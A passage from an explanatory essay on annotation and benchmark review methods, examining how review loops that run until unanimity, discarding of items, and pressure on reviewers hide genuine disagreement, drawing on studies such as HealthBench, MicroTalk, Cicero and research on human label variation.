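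At least one serious fault seems to have passed review. The translation of Theorem 12.6 included the theorem's conclusions among its assumptions, which made the proof trivial and the theorem useless. The published procedure requires a translation to pass review before another agent tries to prove it. The fault was discovered only when that agent later needed the theorem for a different proof.

Section 10 passed review on the first attempt, but agents later modified 82 of its 914 definitions and theorems to fit the rest of the project, the highest share of any of the 14 sections. These modifications aren't a count of review failures, because Section 10 depends heavily on other sections and one mismatch between two sources can require many edits. Still, a first-round pass was a poor guide to how much work remained. Nie and colleagues caution that eventual acceptance doesn't prove every translation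 correct, and say that a stronger test would need records of individual objections and an independent assessment of the accepted translations.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is yes

Any item with some support eventually passes an unlimited review loop. Statisticians call a similar problem optional stopping, where a researcher keeps collecting data and retesting until a result is significant. Each test might have a 5% chance of a false positive, but the researcher gets several chances. In a simulation in *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016), the overall false positive rate was about 15%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate can reach 100% if there is no limit on the amount of data.

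If nobody sets the number of tests in advance, the error rate may be impossible to calculate, according to *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023). A review loop that runs "until everyone agrees" has the same problem. Setting a maximum number of rounds in advance would at least make it possible to calculate the error rate.

Stopping early does no harm if the analysis counts all the earlier results. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains that a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, doesn't depend on the stopping rule. The same is true of votes. Suppose four pairs of reviewers each split on an unedited item, and then a fifth pair approves it unanimously. The total is six approvals and four rejections, which suggests support of about 60%, whether the team had planned on ten votes or stopped at the first unanimous approval, but a user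 who sees only the last pair sees two approvals out of two.

*Safe Testing* (2019) describes tests whose limit on false positives holds even if a researcher keeps collecting data until the test succeeds. The tests multiply the evidence from successive batches, so a disappointing batch counts against the result.

The comparison with statistics doesn't fully hold when a team edits an item between reviews. A researcher who collects more data is still testing the same hypothesis, but reviewers of an edited item are judging a new draft. Adding the old rejections to the new votes would penalise a repaired item for faults it no longer has. The remedy is to collect new independent votes on the final draft.

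### Why kappa can't help

A better agreement statistic can't make the final votes informative. When every vote is "approve", as in the example of Ames and Bell, kappa is zero divided by zero. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), which compares kappa-like statistics on a million small tables, reports the same division by zero when all the votes fall into one cell where the raters agree.

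An agreement statistic can be undefined even without a review loop. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rating AI summaries of legal issues both gave every issue the top mark for one quality, which left the statistic undefined. Some papers report a number anyway. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about all 14 models. Perfect agreement produces a kappa of 1 if the scores vary, so the zero presumably stands for "undefined".

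Kappa also becomes unreliable when the votes are merely lopsided. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five AI judges sorted prompts by whether they asked for malicious code or for knowledge. In one collection, all 473 prompts fell into the same category. Average agreement was 97.5%, but chance agreement was so close to 1 that kappa meant little. *Code as a Weapon* recommends using the plain agreement rate for such collections. This is sensible when the judges have voted independently, but after a loop the plain rate is always 100%. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that copes better with lopsided votes, would give a perfect 1 for the same reason.

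### What is left after discarding

When a team drops the items its reviewers object to, the votes on the remaining items are genuine, but those items no longer represent the original pool. Suppose half the candidates have 95% support and half have 60%, and the team keeps only those that four reviewers approve unanimously at the first attempt. It keeps 81% of the well-supported items and 13% of the contested ones. Even though no items were edited, contested items fall from half the pool to about a seventh of the dataset, and average support rises from 78% to 90%.

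*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that examples that are easy for models tend to be those on which annotators agree. This is one reason the examples that survive repeated review tend to be easier. Removing disagreement can therefore raise models' scores even though the models haven't improved.

An objection to a task is not always a good reason to drop it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up coding benchmark, examined 200 tasks flagged as faulty, then discarded 89, edited 68 and left 43 unchanged. Some of the flags were wrong. Deleting all 200 tasks would have been quicker, but it would also have removed sound ones.

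Discarding items can also skew a dataset's subject matter. *HateCheck* (2020), a test for systems that detect hate speech, had five annotators judge each of 3,901 short cases. On 22 of them, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. Many cases were generated by inserting the names of different groups into the same sentence, so deleting only those 22 would have left some groups with less coverage than others. *HateCheck* instead removed all 173 cases made from the same sentences as those 22, which kept the coverage of groups balanced but lost those sentences altogether. Because the paper reports these counts, a user can see that about 0.6% of the original cases were contested. The survival rate that Shi and colleagues published is less informative, because it doesn't show how many of the discarded tasks were broken and how many would have continued to divide experts.

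## When is disagreement more than error?

A loop that repeats until an objection disappears does no harm if the objection was a mistake. Dataset builders have long treated disagreement as error around a single correct label, an assumption that is explicit in a statistical model from 1979.

### One true label, several fallible observers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. The model assumes that every question has one true answer and that every observer has fixed error rates, such as a 10% chance of writing "no" when the truth is "yes". It also assumes that, given the true answer, the observers err independently.

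Measuring the observers' error rates requires the true answers, but finding the true answers requires knowing which observers to trust, so the solution is to start with a guess and improve it. *DawidSkene*, a software implementation from the crowdsourcing company Toloka, uses the current error rates to calculate how probable each answer is, then uses those probabilities to estimate the error rates again, and repeats the two steps.

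Suppose the model has estimated that Ames is right 90% of the time and Bell and Cole 60% of the time each, and that good and bad drafts are equally common. Ames approves a draft and the other two reject it. If the draft is good, the chance of those three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is bad, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the draft is good is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although a majority vote would have rejected it.

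This improves on a majority vote when a question has one right answer. Sirotkina considers such methods suitable for factual work, such as recording the status of a bill. But the model has no category for a reasonable minority view. If Cole rejects every answer that gives a stranger a dose, and most colleagues approve such answers, the model will assign Cole a high error rate and give Cole's next objection less weight, just as it would for a careless reviewer with the same voting record.

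### Sentences with more than one reading

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) disputed the idea that every example has one correct interpretation. In their main task, annotators read a sentence from a medical text and chose the relation it expressed between two terms. One sentence reported signs of a rare fibrosis in patients with kidney failure who had received gadolinium agents, which make MRI scans clearer. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". Aroyo and Welty argue that both readings are reasonable and that most experts cannot tell from the sentence which one applies.

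Disagreement also varied with the clarity of the sentence. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed the relation "treats". Annotators split over a sentence that only hinted at this relation, by saying that when antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. A single label for each sentence would hide that difference. The distribution of answers stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence, far more than the two to four reviewers in most approval loops.

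Stricter instructions reduced disagreement, but in Aroyo and Welty's experience they didn't improve the labels. Under the guidelines for one older project, annotators had to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her leaving to escape the chaos there.

Aroyo and Welty conclude that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative", which is more than their examples support. Whether gadolinium agents cause the disease is a factual question, and the annotators disagreed about what one sentence said about it. Aroyo and Welty also attributed some disagreement to poor work. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that workers weren't blamed for disagreement over those, and then classed workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with nearly everyone.

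Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such splits are more than noise. They used natural language inference, a standard task in which people judge how likely one sentence is to be true given another. They took 500 sentence pairs from five datasets and had 50 crowdworkers rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. They removed 51 workers whose ratings differed greatly from the others' or who had given too few usable ratings, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

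Ratings for a pair of sentences should form a single bell curve if the pair has one true answer and people miss it by varying amounts, but two humps if people read the sentences in two different ways. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. A second hump that arose by chance in one group of people should not help predict another group's ratings.

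For 20% of the pairs, the second peak in the distribution of judgments carried more than a fifth of the weight. In one of these pairs, people differed over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Most pairs had a single peak, so a split vote doesn't always reflect different interpretations. But a small panel can easily miss a real difference in interpretation. If 20% of people hold a second reading, three reviewers chosen at random will all hold the first one 51% of the time (0.8³).

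Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also checked whether people disagreed because they had too little context. The variance of people's ratings rose from 0.34 for pairs of single words to 0.41 for the same words in sentences and 0.56 for the sentences with a full paragraph of context. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the increase, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory. Still, it suggests that an added fact, like the medical history in the ibuprofen question, may not bring readers closer to agreement, because it may give them more to interpret.

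In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Plank reserves "error" for differences with causes such as lapses of attention, and describes separating the two as an open challenge. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and describe a "consensus trap" in which researchers treat human disagreement as technical noise. Perspectivism is the view that differing judgments should be kept and used as data instead of being merged into one label.

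### What divides doctors

Much of this research is about language and offensiveness, where differences of interpretation are easy to accept. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in medicine. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions. In the part they analysed, doctors read a conversation and an AI response and decided whether the response met a written criterion. The 186 doctors made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. They split on 22.5% of the cases and marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, which together put kappa just under 0.4.

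Borgohain and Mariathas first divided up the variance in the met and not-met labels. Which doctor gave the label accounted for 2.4%, so few doctors were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points. Which criterion was being judged accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The criterion explained much less of the variation in whether doctors disagreed, between 3.6% and 6.9% depending on the method. The remaining 81.8% of the label variance depends on the particular case, or on the doctor's reaction to it.

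Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as inconsistency, partly between doctors and partly within each doctor. But their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the residual also includes differences that doctors agree about, such as one response being plainly better than another. The 81.8% therefore can't be read as the share of medical judgment that comes down to opinion.

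The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. For yes-or-no votes, the variance among doctors judging the same case is half the chance that two of them differ. Two doctors differed about 22% of the time, so this variance is 0.11, about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. The criteria account for another 15.8%. That leaves about 23% for differences between responses on which doctors agree, so more than a quarter of the residual is not disagreement.

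The rest of the residual is disagreement, but it may not reflect a difference of opinion. Only two doctors voted in 94.1% of cases, and a one-to-one split is weak evidence of what a larger group would think. Splits on 22.5% of cases could arise if 13% of doctors dissented on every case, or if doctors were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest.

No doctor judged the same case twice, either, so the data can't show whether a doctor's view was stable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If doctors grading AI responses are anywhere near as inconsistent, many of their disagreements would come out differently on another day.

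Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether doctors disagree more when a question is uncertain. A separate group of doctors had tagged each question in part of HealthBench. "Reducible" uncertainty meant information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and "irreducible" uncertainty meant medicine had no clear answer.

| Tag on the question | Cases | Disputed | Odds of a dispute | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
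|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 0.15 | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 0.15 | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 0.39 | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of a dispute are the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones, so 28.0% becomes 0.28/0.72, or 0.39. An odds ratio divides these odds by the baseline odds. With reducible uncertainty, the odds ratio was 2.55, so the odds of a dispute were about two and a half times the baseline, although the rate only roughly doubled. With irreducible uncertainty, the odds ratio was 1.01, so doctors disagreed about as often as when there was no uncertainty, though the interval is also compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

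This is good news for approval loops, because edits can resolve reducible uncertainty. If edits could bring disagreement on questions with reducible uncertainty down to the baseline, the share of disputed cases among them would fall from about 19% to 13%, a drop of nearly a third. This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement. Nobody tested that by editing the questions and asking the doctors again, and in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's experiment, adding context increased disagreement.

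The 1.01 doesn't show that all disagreements between doctors can be resolved. The tag "irreducible" describes uncertainty in the medical question, not whether the doctors judging a response will keep disagreeing. Doctors can agree that a response should say the evidence on a treatment is unsettled, and they can disagree about a response to a clear question, as they did in 13.2% of the cases with no tagged uncertainty. The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in which cases were disputed.

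### The third annotator

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, studied a task where differences of opinion are much easier to see. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. The annotators worked from detailed guidelines with examples in their own dialect, but they still split two to one on 34.1% of the comments.

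Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The comments included 450 hidden checks with a clear answer under the guidelines, and the annotators got 98.3% of them right on average. They differed more in how readily they called a comment sexist. The strictest Moroccan annotator called 55% of the comments sexist, and the most lenient called 33% sexist. The Egyptian annotators' rates were within four percentage points of each other.

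The majority label treats a two-to-one vote like a unanimous one, which affects AI models' scores. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller language models they had trained on the majority labels. These models were marked wrong on 30% to 45% of the contested comments, but on only 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. Many of the answers marked wrong on contested comments matched the third annotator's label.

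GPT-5.6 Terra and the best of the smaller models had similar overall scores (0.80 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect) but made different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra called too many comments sexist, especially religious advice on modest dress, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. A moderation team choosing between them would need to know which kinds of mistakes each one makes.

Some of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, though, didn't match even a minority of the annotators. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice that the model had wrongly flagged as sexist and the smaller models had classified correctly. All three annotators had labelled 23 of these comments "not sexist". But they were only three people aged between 20 and 31, two of them men, and another three from the same country might have disagreed with each other.

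After a team discards the votes, it can't easily recover them from the text. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested how well models could rank contested comments above unanimous ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best result was 0.67. For the HealthBench cases, Borgohain and Mariathas reached 0.58 with simple features such as length, and 0.49 with a numerical summary of the whole text.

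### People who disagree with themselves

The strongest objection to treating disagreement as opinion is that people don't always agree with themselves. Bazaid and Zubiaga checked for this by slipping 96 comments from earlier batches into later ones. On average, the annotators repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time, so they were much more consistent than the pathologists.

This makes it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement was inconsistency. Suppose the three annotators had identical views and differed only through momentary lapses. Labels from two different people would then differ as often as two labels from the same person, or 6.6% of the time. The chance of a split among three people would be one and a half times as high, or about 10%. The actual figure was 34.1%, so most splits seem to come from lasting differences between the annotators. The estimate is rough because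 96 comments is a small sample and some annotators may have remembered their first answer.

Other tasks produce more confusion. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, studied how people interpret the link between two neighbouring sentences, such as reason or contrast, when no word like "because" or "but" marks it. They took 100 passages that the same three crowdworkers had labelled and sorted the 300 labels by hand. They found that 35% of the labels matched at least one other worker's. They attributed 31% to real ambiguity and 15% to the difficulty of the task, for example when a worker overlooked a subtle cue or misread a complicated sentence. Another 11% were errors they could not justify, and 8% came from the format of the task.

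Plain errors made up about a sixth of the labels that matched nobody else's. But errors are not always easy to tell from interpretations. Two workers often chose "no direct relation" when a passage was hard, so a label that looks like an interpretation may only mean that the worker was stuck. Models predicted each worker's choices poorly on these labels, partly because the workers were inconsistent.

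Sometimes nearly all the disagreement is error. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to collect judgments about sentences such as "She began the book", where the reader has to supply a missing verb like "reading". The crowdworkers disagreed, but usually only one label was correct. They had trouble imagining a situation other than the first that came to mind. Treating all their votes as valid views would have preserved these mistakes.

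One way to separate errors from valid variation is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs and explain each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. All four then judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, giving 7,732 verdicts. A label counts as an error if the reason behind it is invalid, and two different labels can both be valid. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the data, the second round came two months later and the annotators judged the pooled explanations blind. They could therefore reject their own earlier reasoning without realising it was theirs.

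Unlike an approval loop, the second round let annotators accept a colleague's reasoning as sound and still keep their own label. In the ibuprofen case, Ames could have called Cole's caution reasonable and still approved the answer, and Cole could have said the same about Ames. The loop offered them only "approve" and "reject". A panel that judges reasons has limits too, because four people may dismiss a good reading that none of them shares.

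Other studies of sentence pairs suggest that annotators' explanations reflect real reasons for their labels. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators who used the same type of reasoning were very likely to choose the same label. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let people choose several labels if they were torn, but in 83% of responses they chose only one. Much of the variation therefore came from people who had a clear answer, although they might not have given the same answer a month later.

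People can also choose the same label while understanding the text differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found this in about 13% of its data. Reviewers in an approval loop usually have to explain a rejection but not an approval, so these differences would go unrecorded. For example, three doctors might approve the same answer for three different reasons, one of which is a misreading.

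### Applying a rule or recording a view

Whether a difference between annotators is an error also depends on what the dataset is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one written rule, from descriptive annotation, in which people give their own views. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation, while a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive annotation.

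In one experiment, 60 annotators in three groups of 20 each labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. On average, two members of this group agreed on 73.9% of the posts, with a kappa of 0.20. The second group followed detailed guidelines and reached 93.7% agreement, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group had only a short definition of hate speech, and its agreement was no better than the first group's, at 72.5% with a kappa of 0.15.

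So people can apply a standard that isn't their own if somebody spells it out. Given only a short definition, the third group seems to have fallen back on their own views. The HealthBench doctors may have been in a similar position, since a brief criterion leaves a lot of room for judgment about whether a response meets it. But the sexism study shows that even detailed guidelines don't guarantee agreement.

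An approval loop suits annotation in which everyone is supposed to follow the same rule. A disagreement then means that somebody has misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and Röttger and colleagues call it "a call to action" in either case. The team can correct the label or rewrite the rule. Unanimous approval means that the reviewers think the item complies with the rule, whether or not they like it. The rule may still be bad, like the guideline that kept Lewinsky in Washington.

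When a dataset is meant to record people's views, the first-round votes are the result. A reviewer who clicked the wrong button should be able to fix it, but asking dissenters to reconsider until they agree pressures them to give the popular answer instead of their own.

Röttger and colleagues warn that teams often choose neither approach, and end up with labels that neither follow one rule consistently nor show the range of views. The ibuprofen team made this mistake by not telling the doctors whether to apply a prescribing guideline or give their own advice.

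## Do reviewers converge because the item improved or because they gave way?

In an approval loop, a dissenter may come to approve an item because an edit fixed the fault they objected to, or they may approve it without that fix. Crowdsourcing researchers have run experiments that keep the item fixed, so that only people's judgments can change. Some use questions with an answer key, so the researchers can distinguish a gain in accuracy from a gain in agreement.

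Suppose two workers disagree, one of them is right, and a coin toss decides who gives way. Afterwards either both are right or both are wrong, so on average one of the two is right, as before. If a team repeated this until everyone agreed on every question, agreement would reach 100% but expected accuracy wouldn't change. A real rise in accuracy therefore means that people with wrong answers gave way more often than people with right ones. But they may have just been joining the majority, which raises accuracy on questions most people get right and lowers it on the rest.

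### Arguing with an answer key

Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, showed crowdworkers a sentence and asked whether it established that a certain person had lived in a certain place. Under the task's rules, holding national office counts as having lived in the country, for example, but working in a city doesn't count as having lived there. A majority vote got only 58% of the 20 test sentences right. Hiring more voters barely helped because on many sentences most workers were wrong, so joining the majority would have been a poor strategy.

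In an experiment on ten of these sentences, 51 workers simply answered, and were right 59% of the time. Another 116 workers answered, wrote down their reasoning, and then read an argument for the opposite answer before deciding whether to switch. They finished at 71%. But they had already scored 66% before reading the opposing argument, so more than half of the gain may have come from having to write down a reason. (Drapeau and colleagues could not exclude the possibility that the extra work put off weaker workers.)

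Opposing arguments can also mislead. In an early prototype, bad arguments led almost as many workers to abandon right answers as sound arguments led to abandon wrong ones. Drapeau and colleagues therefore selected workers whose written reasons scored as more complex than average on a readability formula. These workers' accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after they reconsidered their answers. With this filter, the full procedure got 84% of the sentences right, compared with 64% for the best voting method on the same budget.

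Good writing persuaded people too. On five sentences, workers who read other workers' arguments changed their answers 20% of the time, while those who read the researchers' arguments changed theirs 46% of the time. The share of changes that ended on the right answer didn't differ detectably between the two groups. Final accuracy was nine percentage points higher with the researchers' arguments, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.08). In an approval loop, an articulate colleague may win over more dissenters without being right more often.

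*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the written counterargument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. Either could end the chat by declaring that they would not agree. On 23 sentences, including the 20 from *MicroTalk*, chatting raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while a single written counterargument raised it by 6.8. The readability filter made little difference in a pilot, so Chen and colleagues trained workers to recognise a good argument instead.

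Their other task was a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames. Workers had to pick, from a list of seven to ten words, the one related to a positive clue and unrelated to all the negative clues. Twelve workers solved seven puzzles each, and discussion raised the number of correct answers from 56 out of 84 (66.7%) to 83 (98.8%). If they had settled disagreements by coin toss, the expected number would have stayed at 56, so the workers with wrong answers must have done nearly all the switching. This is strong evidence that discussion can correct people, though under favourable conditions. Expert testers had confirmed that each puzzle had one best answer, and workers earned a bonus for giving it as their final answer.

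The results on the sentences are less secure. Drapeau and colleagues used only sentences whose correct answer was "yes", so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have looked like an improvement in accuracy. Chen and colleagues reused those sentences and added three more.

It also matters whether workers respond to the reasons others give or just to the fact that others disagree. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared the two. Its 316 main participants first labelled texts alone, then joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of written discussion, each member privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". Two smaller groups reconsidered their labels without discussion. One group of 26 workers could do so after seeing how others had voted, and another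 of 24 could do so without seeing the votes.

On 25 sentences with an answer key, taken from the same collection as those in *MicroTalk*, workers' scores improved after discussion but not after merely seeing the votes. This suggests that the reasons given in discussion caused the improvement, but the comparison groups were small. The scoring also left out everyone who answered "irresolvable", so the workers who discussed may have scored higher partly because doubtful answers were excluded. The workers who only saw the votes could still have been swayed by them. If they switched from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right, they could have agreed more while their scores stayed the same.

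### Agreeing without one

Schaekermann and colleagues ran the same procedure on 40 Amazon product reviews, asking whether each was sarcastic. They chose reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two. On a scale where 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split, disagreement averaged 0.85 for the reviews and 0.61 for the sentences about where people had lived. Groups had no rulebook to consult about sarcasm, but once the analysis took other factors into account, they settled those arguments at least as readily as the ones about where people had lived.

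Nobody can say whether those settlements were correct, so they count only as gains in agreement. Some were probably real corrections, as when one worker reread a review and realised the whole thing was a joke. But if groups settle matters of taste about as often as matters of fact, reaching a settlement is poor evidence that the question had a correct answer.

The groups' own explanations were more informative. If every member attributed the disagreement to personal taste, the estimated odds of settling were 88% lower than if none did (e^−2.16 ≈ 0.12). The odds were about 77% lower for vague definitions, and likewise for contradictory evidence. This fits the distinction between resolvable and persistent disagreement. However, workers gave these explanations after the discussion, and some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. On the sentences with an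 answer key, groups that blamed missing context were more likely to settle on the right answer, while groups that thought the case needed an expert were more likely to settle on the wrong one.

Groups in which one member wrote much more than another also settled more often. On sentences with a key, these lopsided groups were also more often right when they settled. One person may have worn down the rest, but perhaps the talkative member was often the one who had understood the rules.

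Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink, the tendency to suppress doubts and go along with the group. Their evidence is that groups of three ended up with the original majority's label about half the time (either 63 or 73 of 136 cases, based on the test statistic they report). But the other half combines cases where the lone dissenter won with cases that nobody settled. If most of these were unsettled, the majority still won nearly every time a group agreed. A better test would count only the settled cases and compare how often each side won. Where an answer key exists, the test would also show how often each side was right.

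The "irresolvable" option let a worker who remained unconvinced say so and still finish the job, which a reviewer in an approval loop usually cannot do.

In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) observe that complete labelling guidelines are often impractical to write, even for concepts that seem simple. Incomplete guidelines lead to conflicting labels. Screening out poor workers doesn't prevent these conflicts and can lead a team to reject honest work. They propose collecting the distinctions that workers make and deciding afterwards how to use them. The workers don't have to agree first, so they have less reason to give way.

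### When the item changes too

Approval loops also change the item, and experiments on iterative work show that such changes can improve it. *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) compared workers who built on each other's drafts with workers who each worked alone. The tasks were writing, brainstorming and transcription. Building on earlier drafts raised average quality in all three, and the gain was statistically significant in writing and brainstorming.

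But iteration also reduces the variety of responses and can get stuck at a local maximum, a draft that no small change would improve even though a completely different draft would be better. That may be acceptable for an answer key, where the goal is one good answer, but the lost variety matters when several good answers exist. Each revision of the ibuprofen answer started from "Take 400 mg with food", whereas a doctor writing from scratch might have begun by sending the patient to a pharmacist.

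A review loop can improve an item and still narrow the range of views that went into it, so higher average quality doesn't show that the dissenting reviewers changed their minds.

### Experts who see the group's estimate

The Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, is an older way of getting experts to converge. As Schaekermann and colleagues summarise it, experts give estimates with reasons, a facilitator circulates a summary, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. They stay anonymous and never deal with each other directly. The process ends after a fixed number of rounds or when everyone agrees. Organisations use it for forecasting and policy, where nobody can check the answer at the time.

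Convergence in such a process doesn't by itself show that the estimates have become more accurate. Suppose five experts estimate that a task takes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80 hours. They learn that the median is 30, and each moves halfway towards it, so their new estimates are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 55. The range has halved from 70 hours to 35, but the median is still 30. If the task takes 30 hours, four experts have moved closer to the truth and the fifth was already right. If it takes 80, the median is as wrong as before, and the one expert who was right is now off by 25 hours.

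The median improves only if people with poor estimates move further than people with good ones. Sharing reasons can cause this, because an expert who knows something the others don't can tell them. A summary of the numbers alone pulls everyone equally towards the middle. Similarly, in the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, the scores of workers who saw only the votes, without reasons, didn't improve.

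Anonymity removes some of the pressure to conform, because nobody knows which estimate is the boss's, but people can still see when their own estimate differs from everyone else's. The stopping rule also matters. A Delphi process with a fixed number of rounds can end with the experts still divided, and the facilitator can then report the spread, whereas an approval loop that stops only at unanimity leaves no spread to report.

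Schaekermann and colleagues cite research by Nemeth, who found that jurors who had to be unanimous had more conflict, changed their assessments more often, and felt more confident in the verdict. The extra conflict may be healthy, because people with opposing views have to engage with each other. But a unanimity rule may also raise reviewers' confidence, so a team can't check for reluctant approvals just by asking reviewers how sure they are.

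### What another objection costs

On a crowdsourcing platform, a worker may not get paid if the client (the "requester") dislikes their answer. Rejections can also keep the worker out of later jobs, because requesters often admit only workers with a good record. Drapeau and colleagues, for example, required at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 97% acceptance rate. A worker with exactly 1,000 tasks would lose access to such jobs at the 31st rejection. Even a worker confident in an unusual answer therefore has a reason to give the expected one.

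In their review *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) write that the threat of non-payment makes workers in the Global South suppress their own cultural judgments and guess "what the requester wants". They call this "performative alignment". If it is common, some of the agreement in annotated data reflects shared guesses about what the client wants.

The incentive is clear, but the review doesn't measure its effect on labels, and its evidence is weaker than its wording suggests. Munir and colleagues cite three studies for the claim about guessing, but they give no figures from them and don't describe how the studies established what workers privately thought. One of the three is also their source for the observation that some women in South Asia annotate in secret because of norms at home. The review grouped 346 papers by theme, which is a good way to identify the problems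 researchers have described but can't show how many workers have them.

Annotators can give way in an approval loop just as reviewers can. If reviewers keep returning a label, the annotator may change it while still believing the first version was right. The reviewers' final approvals would then all be sincere, but they would hide the annotator's disagreement.

Munir and colleagues recommend structured deliberation, in which annotators share their reasons. Three reviewers screened papers for their own review, and when they disagreed, the team talked until it reached consensus. That is a sensible way to apply inclusion criteria, but it also shows that the procedure comes naturally even to people who have written at length about its dangers.

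The time it takes to defend an objection can discourage a reviewer even if pay is secure. In *Cicero*, discussing a sentence took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds to reconsider after reading a counterargument. Chen and colleagues paid for the discussions. Suppose instead that a reviewer earns 50 cents per item and spends three minutes on the first reading, a rate of $10 an hour. If an objection leads to three more rounds of two minutes each without extra pay, the item takes nine minutes and the rate falls to $3.33 an hour. Even an honest reviewer may start to wonder whether the objection is worth repeating.

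Schaekermann and colleagues gave extra labelling tasks to workers with few disagreements to discuss, so that nobody could finish sooner by guessing what others would say. Members of a group also couldn't see each other's revised answers until they had submitted their own. But each worker could earn a 50-cent bonus for every case in which the whole group chose the correct answer, so a lone dissenter could cost two other people money. The bonus was half of what workers earned for an entire 15-minute stage.

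These experiments show little about rank, because the participants were strangers of equal standing. Schaekermann and colleagues gave theirs random pseudonyms. Many dataset teams consist of colleagues, and some have a formal hierarchy. In *SaaS-Bench*, the senior expert could accept a task over a milder objection, so a junior expert had less to gain by insisting on one. Reviewers have even more reason to stay silent when the person who can overrule them also assigns their next job. Discussion among such colleagues may not correct errors as well as it did among anonymous puzzle solvers.

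### When an AI goes first

In many projects, an AI model now produces the first draft and people check it. Munir and colleagues warn that this creates anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgments towards it. They write that people are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it. They cite Levy and colleagues (2021), who report in their title that experts "mediate model errors but take less initiative". That is, people may correct what the model offers but be less likely to add what it left out.

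Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tried to find out which kind of disagreement disappears. Eighteen volunteers marked the start and end of events in 30 videos, many of them grainy surveillance-style footage, and labelled each event, including whether it was normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five others in which an AI had already suggested events and labels. They could edit, split, merge or delete the suggestions.

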